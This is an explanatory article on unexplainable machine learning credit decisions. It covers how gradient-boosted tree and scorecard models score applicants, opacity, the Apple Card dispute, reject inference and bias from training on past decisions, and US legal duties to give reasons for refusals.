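# Unexplainable machine learning decisions in lending and the question of human control

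## How software decides on loans and what makes a decision unexplainable

Automated credit decisioning is the use of software to approve or refuse applications for loans, credit cards and mortgages, and to set the amount and price of the credit. Lenders have used statistical formulas for this since the middle of the twentieth century. The older formulas fit on a printed page, and anyone who had the page could work out why an applicant had failed. Many lenders now use machine learning models instead of these formulas or alongside them. A computer fits the model to records of past loans, and the model can combine hundreds of pieces of information in ways that no person wrote down. Lenders like these models because they expect fewer bad loans, but they may be unable to tell from the model itself why it refused a particular person. Regulators, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how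 much that matters, whether an explanation computed afterwards solves the problem, and whether the lender still controls its own decisions.

### One application, step by step

Suppose Nora asks an online lender for an $8,000 loan, to be repaid over three years. She enters her income, job and housing costs. The lender then buys her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. The report shows which accounts she holds, how much of her available credit she has used, whether she has paid late and how often she has recently applied for credit. Each piece of information that the lender's model uses is called a feature.

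Some lenders use more than credit reports to assess applicants. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) lists utility payments, cash flow through a bank account and web-browsing history among these "alternative data". The bank Goldman Sachs used some applicants' records of buying Apple devices, but stopped after concluding that this did not make its decisions more accurate. Ordinary credit records can also be wrong or incomplete, which can lead to a mistaken refusal whatever model the lender uses. The Department cited a 2013 finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors large enough to raise their cost of borrowing. It added that payday lenders do not usually report loans that people pay off, although unpaid ones often appear on credit records.

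The model uses Nora's features to estimate the probability that she will default. Suppose the estimate is 26%. The lender compares this with its cutoff, the estimated risk (or score) at which it switches from approval to refusal. In the simplest case, the cutoff is the point where lending stops being profitable on average. If a repaid loan earns the lender a profit *g* and a default costs it *l*, then lending to someone with default probability *p* is profitable on average only when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, or when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a profit of $900 and a loss of $6,000, the cutoff is 900/6,900, or about 13%, which is half of Nora's estimated risk.

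The lender also has policy rules that apply regardless of the model's estimate, such as refusing loans to people under 18 or to anyone with a recent bankruptcy. If an applicant fails one of these rules, any employee can state the reason. Applicants who pass the rules and the cutoff get an offer, though the lender may send cases close to the cutoff to a human underwriter. The lender refuses Nora's application. In the United States, it must then give or offer her an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons for the refusal, meaning the few factors that counted most against her.

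People at the lender chose the data, the cutoff and the rules, and can explain those choices, but they may not be able to explain how the software reached its estimate.

### A loan officer, a scorecard and a machine learning model

Before statistical scoring, a credit manager estimated whether an applicant would repay by "judgment" or "intuition". According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, this included assumptions about women's ability to handle money and the effect of childbearing on their income, so women, single or married, typically had to find a man to co-sign. An applicant could ask the manager for a reason and get one, but it was hard to check whether it was the real reason. Lenders introduced statistical scoring partly to get rid of this kind of judgment.

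A scorecard is a credit model that adds up points for each fact about an applicant. Here is a made-up one, with Nora's results.

| Fact about Nora | Her points | Most points available | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late payment in the past year | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| 82% of available credit drawn | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Oldest account three years old | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Debt payments take 30% of income | 45 | 55 | 10 |
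| Total | 125 | 240 | 115 |

The cutoff is 150, so she falls short by 25. The points are a rescaling of the logarithm of the odds of default, or log odds, the scale on which most credit models add up their evidence. On this card, every additional 20 points halves the odds of default. A score of 150 corresponds to a default risk of 13%, and Nora's 125 to the 26% above. She lost the most points for her drawn credit and the next most for the late payment, so her notice would list those two first. If she pays down her balances enough to earn all 60 points on the drawn-credit line, and nothing else changes, her score rises to 170, her estimated risk drops to 7%, and the same lender will approve her.

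The lender could instead replace the scorecard with gradient-boosted trees, a model that sums the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Nora's 82% might appear in a hundred of them, combined with the age of her oldest account in one and with her recent applications in another. The same 82% may raise the estimate sharply for her and hardly at all for someone with a twenty-year record. No line in the model shows how much drawn credit adds to the estimate, because the amount depends on the applicant's other details. Everything else, including the cutoff, the rules and the notice, stays the same, so Nora can't tell from her letter which sort of model the lender used.

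### Three kinds of opacity

A decision is opaque when the people affected by it or responsible for it cannot find out the reasons for it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity that people often confuse. Its examples of opaque classification include credit scoring and loan qualification.

The simplest reason a decision can't be explained is secrecy. A company keeps its model secret to protect it from competitors or to stop applicants from gaming it. Applicants, journalists and researchers then don't know how the model works. The lender may not know either, if it bought the model from a supplier that won't disclose the details. Disclosure would solve this problem, because someone does know how the model works.

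Lack of technical knowledge is a different obstacle. A person may have full access to the model and still not understand it. This might be true of Nora, of the employee who answers her call, or of a bank director who approved the system. A data scientist could explain the model to them.

Of the three forms, only complexity makes a decision unexplainable even to the people who built the model. Burrell traced it to machine learning itself, in which a computer optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and the outcome does not fit the way people reason. The builders can rerun Nora's application and get 26% each time, and they can print every branch of every tree. But they cannot explain the result in a way that is both short enough for a person to follow and true to the calculation.

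A single refusal can be unexplainable in several ways at once, and Nora would find a secret four-line scorecard as baffling as a model with a thousand decision trees. The remedies are very different, though. A law that forces lenders to disclose their models would let her understand the scorecard but would do almost nothing to explain the trees. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since a person can just about read a model of ten shallow trees but may not be able to follow a scorecard with three hundred overlapping features.

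### "Computer says no" and the unexplained yes

The popular name for this problem, "Computer says no," comes from *Little Britain*, a BBC sketch comedy of the 2000s. Carol Beer, a bank employee played by David Walliams, types in a customer's request, looks at the screen and gives that answer. She does not know why and shows no interest in finding out. The phrase now names two complaints, that nobody can give a reason and that nobody within reach can change the answer. Politicians also make the first complaint. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons warned that regulators' "wait-and-see" approach was leaving consumers exposed to opaque automated decisions, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

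The joke leaves out customers whom the computer approves on poor terms. The best-known dispute over an opaque lending decision began with such a customer. In August 2019 Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card, a credit card that people could apply for on a phone and start using within minutes. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. That November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a couple's property as shared. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm. A customer service agent could explain neither the algorithm nor the gap, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's. "Hard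 to get to a human for a correction though," he wrote, in a post that PaymentsJournal reproduced from the *New York Times*. Within days Goldman Sachs reviewed both women's files, raised their limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published the findings of its investigation in March 2021. It ran a regression analysis on Goldman Sachs's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through neutral-looking rules with unequal effects. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared usually had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. When the Department asked the bank to explain its decisions on the people who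 had complained to the Department, the bank named the factors in every case, such as credit score, debt, income, share of available credit used and missed payments.

On the available evidence, the case that made "black box" lending famous was a case of secrecy and untrained staff. The bank had reasons for its decisions, but they did not reach the person on the telephone. However, Goldman Sachs produced the explanations itself, and the Department judged them consistent with the bank's credit policy, which is a weaker test than checking that those factors drove the model's output. The regression shows that the bank treated men and women alike on the whole, but it does not explain one couple's twentyfold gap. The Department also warned that lawful inputs such as income and credit history reflect past discrimination, so complying with the law does not make the scores fair in a wider sense.

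The dispute also exposed a gap in the rules. The Department noted that federal law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. The bank therefore owes no notice to a woman it approves at a twentieth of her husband's limit. After the complaints, Apple's website began to give a general description of the data used to set credit terms. The companies also set up a programme that gives some declined applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying, but it did not help people who had received a card with a low limit. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

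### How many lenders use such models

Official surveys usually count firms and AI systems rather than loan decisions, so they show only roughly how often AI is used to decide on loans. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates how financial firms treat customers), covered 118 firms, including banks, insurers and non-bank lenders. Three quarters of them used AI. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of all reported uses. But operations and IT was the largest area of use, and retail banking made up only 11%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that the use of AI in managing credit risk was "still in its infancy" overall, although some firms already used gradient-boosted trees to screen and score applications and to set prices.

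The two regulators repeated their survey in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. This time 86% of 196 firms used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions against reading that as a trend, because the questions and the mix of firms had changed, and most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

The European Central Bank's (ECB) *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 large banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Those ten were about 67% of the ECB-supervised banks that reported using such systems, which puts the total near 15. *AI's impact on banking* by Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) gives 110 supervised banks in the 2024 data, so roughly one in seven scored borrowers with AI, mostly with models built from decision trees. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31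 countries, by contrast, 299 of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). That survey's question also covered generative AI and every kind of risk decision, and the survey came from the research firm FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI.

Most figures on full automation cover AI in general rather than lending. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that no more than 9% of firms used AI agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes. That figure is a poor measure of automation in ordinary lending, where a scoring model and a cutoff can approve or refuse a loan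 without an agent. The banks in the ECB workshops said that people make the credit decisions with the model's support, except on small retail loans, which some banks automate. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

In 2024, 46% of firms told the Bank of England and FCA that they had only "partial understanding" of their AI, while 34% reported "complete understanding". The regulators attributed this largely to models from outside suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A supplier's model need not be more complex than a bank's own, so some of this lack of understanding probably comes from secrecy rather than complexity.

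Most banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, though they did not agree on what explaining means. But the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 said the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was not tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex AI. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 63% of banking leaders would accept a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain.

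## Why a model trained on past loans contains no readable reasons

Nora's scorecard showed what each fact cost her. Gradient-boosted trees do not, because of the way a computer builds them.

### How a computer fits the trees

The lender starts with a file of past loans. Each row records what the lender knew about a borrower when they applied, and whether they defaulted within a set period (1 if they did, 0 if not). Suppose the file has 6,000 borrowers, of whom 600 defaulted.

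The developers then choose a measure of error, usually log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 10% chance that a borrower will default and she repays, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If she defaults, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Training is a search for a model with a low average loss, which does not depend on whether people can understand the model.

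The program starts by giving every borrower the same estimate, the average default rate of 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds. It then builds a tree to reduce the errors in that estimate. It tries every feature and every possible dividing line (more than 50% of credit drawn, more than 51%, and so on), keeps the split that reduces the error most, and divides the resulting groups in the same way. Suppose one final group is 1,000 borrowers whose oldest account was less than four years old and who had drawn more than 80% of their credit. At the average rate, 100 of them would have defaulted, but 172 did. The tree adds 0.8 to the log odds of everyone in the group, which is the 72 extra defaults divided by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives this formula for the first tree's output.

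The program now recalculates every borrower's error, fits a second tree to the errors that remain, and repeats these steps for each further tree. Developers usually add only a small part of each tree's output, a twentieth in Sudjianto and Burakov's experiments, so a good fit takes many trees. They stop when further trees no longer reduce the error on loans they kept out of training. XGBoost, a popular program for this, can produce thousands of trees, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), by the US non-profit FinRegLab and a group of banks.

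The finished model is a sum:

*F* = *b* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₘ

Here *b* is the starting value, each *t* is the output of one tree for this applicant, and *F* is the applicant's log odds of default. The probability of default is *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*F*)).

### What did credit use contribute?

A shorter scorecard than the one in the previous section might have three features, with points in log odds. Everyone starts at −3.25. The card adds 1.0 if the applicant has drawn more than 80% of her credit, 0.5 if her oldest account is less than four years old, and 0.7 if she paid late in the past year. All three apply to Nora, so her total is −1.05, which converts to a risk of 26%. Credit use contributed 1.0 to her total, as it does for every applicant who has drawn more than 80%, whatever else is in the file and whichever feature one adds first. Without it, Nora would be at −2.05, or 11%, and the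 lender would approve her.

Now replace the card with a model of two trees, starting from −2.2.

| Tree | Applicant | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldest account under four years, more than 80% drawn (Nora) | +0.8 |
| 1 | Oldest account under four years, 80% or less drawn | −0.3 |
| 1 | Oldest account four years or more, more than 80% drawn | +0.1 |
| 1 | Oldest account four years or more, 80% or less drawn | −0.2 |
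| 2 | Late payment in the past year (Nora) | +0.35 |
| 2 | No late payment in the past year | −0.1 |

Nora's total is −2.2 + 0.8 + 0.35, which is −1.05 again, so she gets the same 26%. Her late payment still worsens her total by 0.45 compared with a clean year, as it would anyone's, but credit use no longer has a definite effect.

Another applicant also paid late but has an older file than Nora and has drawn little credit. That applicant's total is −2.05, which is 1.0 lower than Nora's. One way to measure how much of this gap comes from credit use is to change the other applicant's features to Nora's one at a time. If credit use changes first, the output of the first tree rises from −0.2 to +0.1, so credit use contributes 0.3 and the shorter file contributes the other 0.7. If the file changes first, the output falls from −0.2 to −0.3, and the change in credit use then adds 1.1. Depending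 on the order, Nora's short history either counted heavily against her or helped her slightly.

Both accounts match the model's arithmetic exactly. The model contains a number for the combination but none for either part, so examining the trees more closely can't show which account is right. Lenders often average over the possible orders, which gives the Shapley value (0.7 for credit use here), but that averaging rule isn't part of the model.

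Developers want models to pick up combinations like this because they improve predictions. For example, FinRegLab says a recent late payment on a credit card may be a much weaker sign of trouble if the customer rarely uses that card. It also notes that people who use a moderate share of their credit may be safer than people who use almost none. Developers can capture some of this by building separate scorecards for different kinds of applicant, but they seldom build more than a dozen.

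To test what the traditional approach misses, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated borrowers for whom a young credit file lowered the risk at high credit use and raised it at low use. The standard scorecard statistic gives each range of file ages a single value for the whole population. Where file age carried material evidence, that value pointed in the right direction in only 28% of cases. This shows that one fixed value per fact can be badly wrong for individuals, which is a fair argument for accepting a model that is harder to read. The figure doesn't measure how often this happens in real lending, because they built the reversal into the simulation.

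With two trees, a person can list every order in which to change one applicant's features into another's, but ten features can be changed in 3,628,800 orders. A model of 500 trees, each four questions deep, scores Nora by adding 500 numbers that depend on up to 2,000 answers. The individual numbers also become hard to interpret. The 0.8 in the first tree came from 172 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, but a number in the 300th tree corrects errors left by the previous 299, so it doesn't correspond to any group's default rate. FinRegLab accepts that one attribute's contribution to a lower score "may not be easy to isolate".

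### What the developers know

The developers have the training records and the code. They chose the features and the measure of error, and they can measure the average error on loans the model was not trained on. According to FinRegLab, banks also keep an underwriting model fixed between updates instead of letting it change with each new loan.

People at the lender don't know why this combination of facts gave this score. The search through past loans set 80% as the point at which credit use becomes dangerous for people with short credit histories, and no one at the lender chose that number. A different sample of loans might have set it at 74% or led to a question about recent applications instead.

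A low average error is also poor evidence about any one applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov could check this because they had invented their borrowers and knew each one's true risk. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Their model scored between 0.863 and 0.869, and the true risks scored between 0.865 and 0.870, so the model had almost no room to improve on this measure. But its estimates for refused applicants were typically off by 0.23 to 0.30 in log odds. An error of 0.3 would put Nora's true risk at 21% or 32% instead of 26%. She would fail the 13% cutoff either way, but an error of that size could change the result for an applicant closer to it.

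A model's errors can also differ between groups. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Including gender and race in the model would have corrected the errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair lending law. An audit like this can show that women's scores are too pessimistic overall, but not why a particular woman received her score.

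This gap can affect the staff who deal with refusals. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to end an investigation by Massachusetts. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, describes a model that Earnest used to generate reasons for its refusals. Sometimes this model produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had declined the application, allegedly without any insight into the lending model. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

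### Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid

The training file records repayment only for people who received a loan, another weakness that would remain even if the model were simple. The US platform Lending Club published data on its refusals as well as its loans. In 2012 it issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so repayment outcomes cover only 14% of the applications. The loan amounts aren't quite comparable either, because the amount on an issued loan may be what remained after Lending Club's credit department reduced it, while the amount on a rejected application is what the person asked for.

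The missing applicants are not a random sample. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that in the 2014 data, the lowest credit score among funded applicants was 662, and 66% of declined applications were below it. A tree fitted to the funded loans cannot split applicants below 662 because it has no data there, so it gives an applicant with a score of 550 the same output as an otherwise identical applicant with a score of 662. A scorecard based on a straight-line formula would keep raising its estimate of risk as the score fell, but that is also a guess.

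The seriousness of the problem depends on how the lender made its earlier decisions. If it used only facts in the file, people with the same record should default at the same rate whether or not it approved them, and the main problem is that some kinds of record are rare among approved borrowers. If staff also used information that nobody recorded, the approved borrowers may be better risks than their records suggest. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that manually rejects people with a court judgment against them despite a good score.

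Kozodoi and colleagues measured the size of the effect using data from Monedo, a fintech company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the customer fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the ordinary way. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted applicants, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A method that took the refused applicants into account reduced the error to about 0.01.

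Lenders try to make up for the missing outcomes of refused applicants with reject inference, either by assigning them likely outcomes or by adjusting the model for their absence. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several versions on the random approvals. The last column gives the average share of bad loans if the lender approves 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
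|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label each one by the existing model's score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Assume a default rate for each band of scores | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| "Bias-aware self-learning" | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, in the last row, filters the refused applicants, labels only those a simple model scores very high or very low, retrains on the enlarged dataset and repeats. It did best on every measure, but the researchers call the potential of reject inference modest. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute between people who attribute any gain to chance and people who see a moderate improvement. New methods keep appearing, such as the one in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025), which combines detecting unusual applicants with testing how confident the model is.

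Bücker's objection is more basic. To learn from the records alone how refused applicants would have behaved, a statistician needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence approval. A competent lender uses whatever predicts repayment, so no such characteristic is left. Bücker went back to a study he had co-written on a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. That study had relied on the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address, which had no detectable influence on acceptance but no detectable relation to repayment either. In the Lending Club data, the credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it influenced approval about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. If Bücker is right, these corrections rest on assumptions that a lender can't test with its own records.

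Approving applicants at random avoids this problem, but it is expensive when two thirds of the loans go bad. Scoring previously rejected applicants with the new model is a cheaper check. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which used bank statements to score small businesses in Malaysia, did this for 264 rejected applicants and concluded that the rejections had been "data-driven rather than arbitrary". Without repayment records, though, this can show only that the model's scores match the earlier decisions.

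The gap can also carry over from one model to the next, since each model decides whose repayment the lender will observe. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that accuracy fell slightly in this kind of cycle. According to Bücker, their later work found that reject inference can raise accuracy during repeated retraining while recall, the share of relevant cases a model identifies, falls sharply. A lender that tracked only accuracy would think its model was improving.

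How a lender treats refused applicants in the training data affects reasons as well as predictions. If the lender includes them with assumed outcomes, part of the case against Nora may come from defaults that never happened. If it leaves them out, the features count differently as evidence. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 8.7% of all applicants would default, but only 3.3% of those approved under an earlier policy. When the researchers compared applicants refused by the new model with approved applicants instead of all applicants, information on credit cards and other revolving credit counted as stronger evidence of default, by an average of 0.54 in log odds. For missed payments the difference was 0.74. An increase of 0.5 in log odds raises an 11% risk of default to 17%.

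### Models that copy earlier decisions

A lender may instead train a model on whether its staff approved each application, since every application has a decision even when its repayment outcome is missing. The model then estimates the chance that a loan officer would have approved the application, rather than the chance that the applicant would repay.

The Massachusetts case contains an allegation of this kind. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule its models on approvals and interest rates, and Earnest had no written policy on when they should do so and no set way of recording it. An underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate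 decisions from its refinancing business. When it announced the settlement, the office called the training material "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The settlement does not quantify the effect, including how many applicants lost a loan because of it.

A model that copies past decisions can make their bias larger. Suppose loan officers approved 60% of applicants from one group of colleges and 45% from another, although their finances were the same. A model that fits these decisions well will give the two groups approval chances of 60% and 45%. If the lender then approves everyone whose chance is above 50%, it accepts all of the first group and none of the second, and the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 100. A real lender's model would use more features and the result would be less extreme, but the mechanism would be the same.

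*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hassani trained models on US mortgage applications from 2019 to predict approval or denial. The models increased the racial bias already present in the data. Those public records lack much of what a mortgage lender knows about an applicant, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens when a model learns from past decisions than about the size of the bias at any particular bank.

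Even if the model were a short scorecard, nobody could fully explain an applicant's score. The card might show that she lost 20 points because of her college, but that deduction would come from the opinions of underwriters who did not record them and may have left the company.

### Overlapping features, unfamiliar data and neural networks

Credit features also repeat one another. If a file holds two records of the same missed payment, deleting either one leaves the information in the other. Each record therefore looks irrelevant on its own, even though the missed payment may have decided the case.

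Real features overlap less perfectly, but still a lot. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how well each group of features in their simulation separated defaulters from other borrowers. The groups' separate scores added up to 4.56, but the whole record scored only 2.51 because several groups reflected the same financial stress. Instalment debt scored 0.68 alone but added only 0.01 once the other features were known. Whether instalment debt matters therefore depends on whether it is considered alone or alongside the other features.

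Developers of traditional scorecards mostly avoid this by keeping one or two of several similar features. FinRegLab points out that this also hides a choice. A developer might have four versions of a customer's highest card limit (with or without store cards, and with or without accounts that belong to someone else) and keep two without knowing what risk each one captures. Developers usually keep little record of what they left out. Machine learning models can keep all four, so the effect of a low limit may be spread over several features that each look minor. Some lenders use dozens of features and others thousands; Monedo's data had 2,409.

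Newer sources of data add to the difficulty. FinRegLab expects cash-flow records from bank accounts to help lenders assess people with little credit history, and lenders can use these records in a simple formula or a complex model. But some unconventional features are hard to accept as reasons even when their effect is clear. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing scorecard included the average default rate of former students from the applicant's college. People had chosen that variable and its weight, and anyone with the scorecard could see how many points it contributed. The rate was still based on other people's loans, and the Attorney General's Office alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

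Neural networks, the main alternative to trees among complex credit models, lack even the yes-or-no questions that trees contain. A network multiplies the applicant's features by weights and adds the results to produce what FinRegLab calls latent features. One of these might be 0.6 times credit use, minus 0.4 times file age, plus 0.9 times recent applications, with negative results set to zero. The network then combines dozens of latent features, sometimes through several layers, into a score. Developers do not define or name these features, and credit use may enter every one. Lenders can limit the number of layers, or the number of inputs to each latent feature, which makes the network easier to check but may make it less accurate. FinRegLab also mentions that developers can adapt pretrained models. This may save a lender time, but the lender may not know which records shaped the part of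 the model it did not train.

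## The legal duty to tell applicants why they were refused

A model of several hundred trees contains no list of reasons, but Nora's lender must still give or offer her one. In the United States, the refusal triggers this duty, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the main rights come from data protection law. They depend largely on how automated the decision was, and the applicant normally has to ask.

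### What a US refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 began as a ban on credit discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and added a duty to explain refusals. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either send her the specific reasons in writing or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

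"Adverse action" includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms, and declining to lend substantially the amount the applicant requested. If Nora asks for $8,000 and the lender offers $3,000, she has a right to the lender's reasons unless she accepts the smaller loan. People who apply for a credit card seldom request a specific amount, so a low limit is usually not less than they asked for. This helps explain why Apple Card customers with small limits had no right to a notice.

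The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the Act, sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part on refusals, bars a lender from writing merely that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The lender must name the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered or scored. It may not leave out any principal reason, even one that the applicant would struggle to connect with repayment, such as the age of her car. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

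A lender can comply with the law and still tell the applicant very little. It "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Nora's full list of reasons could be "share of available credit used", "recent late payment" and "age of oldest account". She would not learn how close she came to the cutoff, or whether paying down her cards would have got her the loan.

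The rule against leaving out a principal reason is also loosened by the lender's having some choice over how to identify those reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The comparison group is the applicant's reference profile. With made-up averages for Nora's four-line scorecard, the two methods produce different refusal letters.

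| Fact about Nora | Her points | Average just above the cutoff | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One late payment in the past year | 40 | 62 | 22 | 65 | 25 |
| 82% of available credit drawn | 15 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Oldest account three years old | 25 | 20 | None | 38 | 13 |
| Debt payments take 30% of income | 45 | 40 | None | 47 | 2 |

If the lender compares her with people who barely passed, her late payment counts most and her short credit history does not count against her at all. If it compares her with all applicants, her drawn credit counts most and her short history comes third. A refusal letter based on either comparison would be lawful, although one would include a reason that the other omits.

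Both methods also need a separate score for each factor. Nora's scorecard has these scores, but the two-tree model in the previous section has none for credit use or account age. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. A lender has no obvious way to check that similarity for a model that doesn't score each factor separately.

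When a lending decision has several stages, the reasons a lender must give depend on where the refusal happened. If the model refuses Nora, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If she passes the model and an underwriter then refuses her, they must come from what the underwriter reviewed, even if the model used the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band and an underwriter refuses her after reviewing her application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

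The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 adds a second duty for decisions based on credit reports. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires anyone who takes adverse action even partly because of such a report to tell the consumer and disclose any credit score used. This applies to employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. The notice also lists up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries, and names the bureau so that the consumer can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

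Those key factors explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision. Nora's lender may have bought a standard score and fed it, with her income and housing costs, into its own model. The regulation's commentary therefore does not let a lender use the key factors in place of its own reasons, and Nora may receive two lists that differ.

### Complexity is no excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that the law does not permit lenders to use models so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The agency pointed to the purposes of the 1976 amendments, which were to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves and to help applicants improve their records or correct mistakes. An inaccurate reason defeats both purposes. If a letter cites a late payment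 when the real reason was the applicant's college, she may spend a year paying on time without improving her chances, and nobody will question the use of her college.

In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has made its decision, only approximate the model. It said lenders would have to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

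The CFPB's next guidance on the subject, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the sample letters in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Lenders could not choose the closest reason on the list if it did not describe the real one. The circular gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that people in that profession earn less. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history", and would probably have to say what kind of shop or goods had counted against her.

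CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, some dated back to 2011 and some to President Trump's first term. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the content of any of them. The agency's new policy was generally not to issue guidance, and it left open the possibility of reinstating some of the documents. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the CFPB has changed its mind about algorithms.

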